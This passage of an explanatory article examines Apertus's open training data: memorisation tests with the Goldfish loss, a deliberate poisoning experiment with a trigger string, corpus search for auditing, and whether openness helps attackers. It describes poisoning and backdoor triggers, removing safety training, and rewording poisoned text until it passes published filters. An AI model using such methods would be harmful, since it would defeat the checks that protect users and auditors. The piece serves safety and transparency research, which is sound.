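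These gaps protect long passages much better than short ones. A passage of 500 tokens has about ten gaps. If the model had an even chance of guessing each one, it would get all ten right about once in 1,000 tries. But a phone number might be only five tokens long, and the chance that the program skips none of them is 0.98⁵, or about 90%. Apertus's privacy filter also leaves phone numbers in, so a number repeated across many web pages has little protection from either measure.

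### Book passages planted in the corpus

To test the method, the team planted passages from Project Gutenberg, a free library of old books, in the training data, repeating different groups of passages between 1 and 128 times. After training, they gave the models the start of each passage and compared the models' next 500 tokens with the real text. Their main measure, Rouge-L, is the share of the real text that appears in the output in the same order, even with other words in between. Unrelated text scores about 0.18 because any two English passages share words such as "the" and "of".

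These are the results for the 70-billion-parameter model after 500 tokens of the original:

| Times in training | Always the most probable token | Random choice among likely tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.178 | 0.175 |
| 1 | 0.184 | 0.178 |
| 8 | 0.183 | 0.175 |
| 32 | 0.185 | 0.180 |
| 128 | 0.188 | 0.180 |

Even 128 repetitions barely raised the score. GPT-Neo, with less than a tenth as many parameters, had completed a large share of repeated passages word for word. When Apertus always chose the most probable token, it often fell into repetitive loops, which could have lowered the score. When it chose tokens randomly instead, as in the second column of scores, the text varied normally and the overlap stayed just as low, so the loops alone don't explain the result.

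The evidence that the Goldfish loss caused the low scores comes from smaller models, because nobody trained a 70-billion-parameter Apertus without it. The team trained models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on the same 83 billion tokens, with and without the Goldfish loss. The loss suppressed copying at all three sizes, although copying rose slightly in the 8-billion-parameter model for the text repeated most often. It did not consistently lower performance on standard tests.

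Averages can hide a few bad cases here, as they did with hospital records. Of 10,672 planted passages, 22 scored 0.7 or more. Hernández-Cano and colleagues found that all 22 came from famous texts such as Shakespeare's plays, the Bible and the US Constitution. The web has many slightly different copies of these texts. If one copy breaks a line in a different place, the preceding 50 tokens change, the hash changes, and the program skips different words, so the model learns from one copy the words skipped in another.

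Reciting the US Constitution harms nobody, but private records also circulate in slightly different copies, such as the Enron replies that quote one another or a volunteer's tidied copy of the housing complaints. The Goldfish loss is unlikely to protect such text, and thoroughly removing near-duplicates before training would help more.

### Poison planted for research

The Apertus team also poisoned its own models with harmless data to test whether the resulting behaviour survives the later training that turns a model into a chatbot. During pretraining only, it added 50 documents for each of several false facts about Pokémon, and 50 conversations, twice each, in which a user writes an English message containing an odd string of characters and gets a reply in German.

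The number of poisoned documents is small. Souly and colleagues found that 100 were too few to make a model write gibberish, though another behaviour might need fewer. The team has published the poisoned documents along with the models, so anyone can test whether the poisoning worked. People who build poison detectors can also try them on a real corpus and then check the results.

### What a corpus search can do

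An auditor can't read all 15 trillion tokens but can search them with a computer-built index. A common kind of index lists every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there, so all the passages that start with "black mould covered" are next to each other. To find them, a program looks at the middle of the list, discards the half that can't contain the phrase, and repeats. Searching a list of 4 trillion positions this way takes about 42 steps.

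The same list makes counting easy. If the passages that start with a tenant's name occupy entries 810 to 822, the name appears 13 times. The program can calculate this without reading the documents, but the auditor should still read them because several people may share the name.

OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025 for its OLMo models, applies this kind of index to a model's answers. It looks for the longest stretches of an answer that appear word for word in the training data, favours the more distinctive ones, and shows the documents that contain them. If a model said that complaints about damp in the council's flats "fell sharply after April 2023", a match might lead the auditor to a news story, and from there to the spreadsheet, where the note about repeat complaints would show that the fall came from a change in counting.

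Audits of open corpora have found serious problems. Langlais and colleagues cite one that found large quantities of phone numbers in RedPajama, a web corpus, and email addresses in peS2o, which also contained thousands of retracted papers. Other researchers found child sexual abuse material in a LAION image dataset. LAION took the dataset offline and later released a cleaned version, and people who had kept the old version could at least find out what was wrong with it.

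### What a search misses

An exact match doesn't prove that a document caused an answer, since the model may have learned the same fact from other pages or put common words together in the usual order. The lack of a match also proves little, because a model can paraphrase. Hohensinner and colleagues consider it an open question whether anyone can trace particular parts of a model's parameters to their sources.

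Some model behaviour has no single source. A model might respond to a caller from a council estate as if they were behind with the rent, although no document in its corpus says that such callers are. This could result from training on small associations in thousands of novels, news stories and court reports. A search would find many documents that mention both estates and arrears, and most would be accurate and harmless by themselves.

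Hidden poisoned data is hard to find because the auditor has to know what to look for. Anyone who knows Apertus's trigger string can find the planted conversations almost instantly. Without the string, an auditor has to find 100 short documents among billions, in a corpus where switching from English to German is common. A real attacker would use a less conspicuous trigger and not publish it.

Both problems get worse when developers use other models to prepare their data, as Pleias did with Llama. Hohensinner and colleagues warn that this adds a second layer of unknown sources. An auditor may trace a model's false statement to a passage in its training data but learn only that another model wrote the passage.

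### The argument that openness helps attackers

Zingg and colleagues argue that comparing fully open models with open-source software leads people to expect too much of the models. Florian Tramèr, one of the four authors, is also listed as an adviser to Apertus, so the criticism does not come from a rival project.

Users of open-source software can rebuild a program from its published code and check that the result is identical to the program on offer, but nobody can do this with a large language model. Training the same model twice on the same data normally gives different parameters. Few organisations could afford to try anyway, as the Apertus team used up to 4,096 specialised processors at a time. A dishonest developer could therefore publish a clean corpus and train on a poisoned one. If somebody found poison in the published corpus, the developer could claim that an outsider had planted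 it on the web.

Several technical remedies exist, but none is ready for large models. One method that lets outsiders verify a training run has worked on a model with about 1 billion parameters. Another runs the training inside secure hardware that certifies how it was done, so outsiders must trust the hardware's manufacturer instead of the developer. Zingg and colleagues consider cryptographic proofs too computationally demanding.

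They also argue that openness can help attackers more than defenders. Anyone with a model's parameters can cheaply remove its safety training or use them to design prompts that get around it. Published data and programs also help attackers, who could, for example, run poisoned text through Apertus's published filters and reword it until it passed. Developers can patch a flaw that users find in ordinary software, but they have no quick and dependable way to repair a model, and nobody can force people who have downloaded it to install a fix.

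Most of this argument concerns open parameters, and it applies equally to models such as Llama and Qwen, whose makers publish the parameters but keep the data secret. Withholding the data doesn't stop anyone from removing a model's safety training. The Apertus team accepts that it can't prevent this, which is one reason it filtered the data before training.

Tests with harmful requests don't suggest that open data makes a model less safe as released. On HarmBench, Apertus's 70-billion-parameter chatbot gave harmful answers to about 10% of direct requests, while the same-sized Llama 3.3 did so for about 25%. With prompts that people had written to trick models, the rates were 36% and 42%. Other fully open models did much better or much worse. The developers' choices in later training probably matter more than whether they published the corpus. But these tests used standard prompts, so they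 don't measure what an attacker could do by studying the data.

The worry about published filters is harder to dismiss. Attackers already know that developers train on Common Crawl and Wikipedia, but knowing the exact filters would save them a good deal of guesswork. A developer could publish the filtered corpus first and the filter later, but until then other researchers would find it harder to check what the filter had wrongly removed.

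Zingg and colleagues' own comparison of open and closed models supports some openness on grounds of trust. Users of a closed model can only question it and watch its answers, while users of an open model can also examine its data, code and parameters. A dishonest developer therefore has more to hide when the model is open. Zingg and colleagues worry that users will take the greater difficulty of deceiving them as proof that the developer is honest.

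Nobody had disguised most of the faults that outsiders have found in public corpora, such as the retracted papers in peS2o and the phone numbers in RedPajama. Secrecy would not have made those corpora safer, and it would have kept the people affected from finding out. Publication does create a privacy risk, because a stranger can search an open corpus for someone's phone number without extracting it from a model. That is a good reason to remove such details before release, but a weak reason to keep the whole corpus secret.

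Publishing a corpus can also expose its developer to lawsuits, since anyone can search it for copyrighted text or personal data. Zingg and colleagues report that legal uncertainty has already reduced the amount of open training data. They suggest judging the data, programs and parameters separately, and don't recommend one level of openness for everybody.

### What closed developers must disclose in the European Union

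The European Union's AI Act requires the makers of general-purpose models, including open ones, to publish a summary of the content they trained on. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and makers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission can enforce the duty from 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

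The Commission published a template for the summary in July 2025. Developers must name the large public datasets they used and describe their crawling, their use of customers' data and any text generated by other models. They must also explain how they handled opt-outs and illegal content, and list the top 10% of web domains by amount of text collected. Smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

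| What an outsider wants to know | Published corpus | EU summary |
|---|---|---|
| Did the developer crawl a certain council's website? | Search the web addresses, if the corpus keeps them | Only if the site is among the largest sources |
| Does the corpus contain a certain tenant's complaint? | Search the text | No answer |
| Which version of a table did the developer use? | Compare the text with old copies | No answer |
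| Did the developer pay for private collections? | The collections themselves, if it may publish them | Whether it has licensing deals, but not every partner |

The summary is still better than no disclosure. The Queensland researchers who traced "vegetative electron microscopy" could link it to Common Crawl only because OpenAI had once chosen to name that source. European law now requires developers to name their main public datasets. A national statistics office with a large website might also appear on the list of domains, but a small council almost certainly wouldn't. A developer that collected text from a million domains could leave 900,000 of them off its list.

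European lawmakers meant the summary to be an overview that protects trade secrets, so it can't be used to search for one person's record. A developer could give outsiders more information without publishing its corpus, for instance by answering searches for a name or web address through a supervised service, but the act does not require this.
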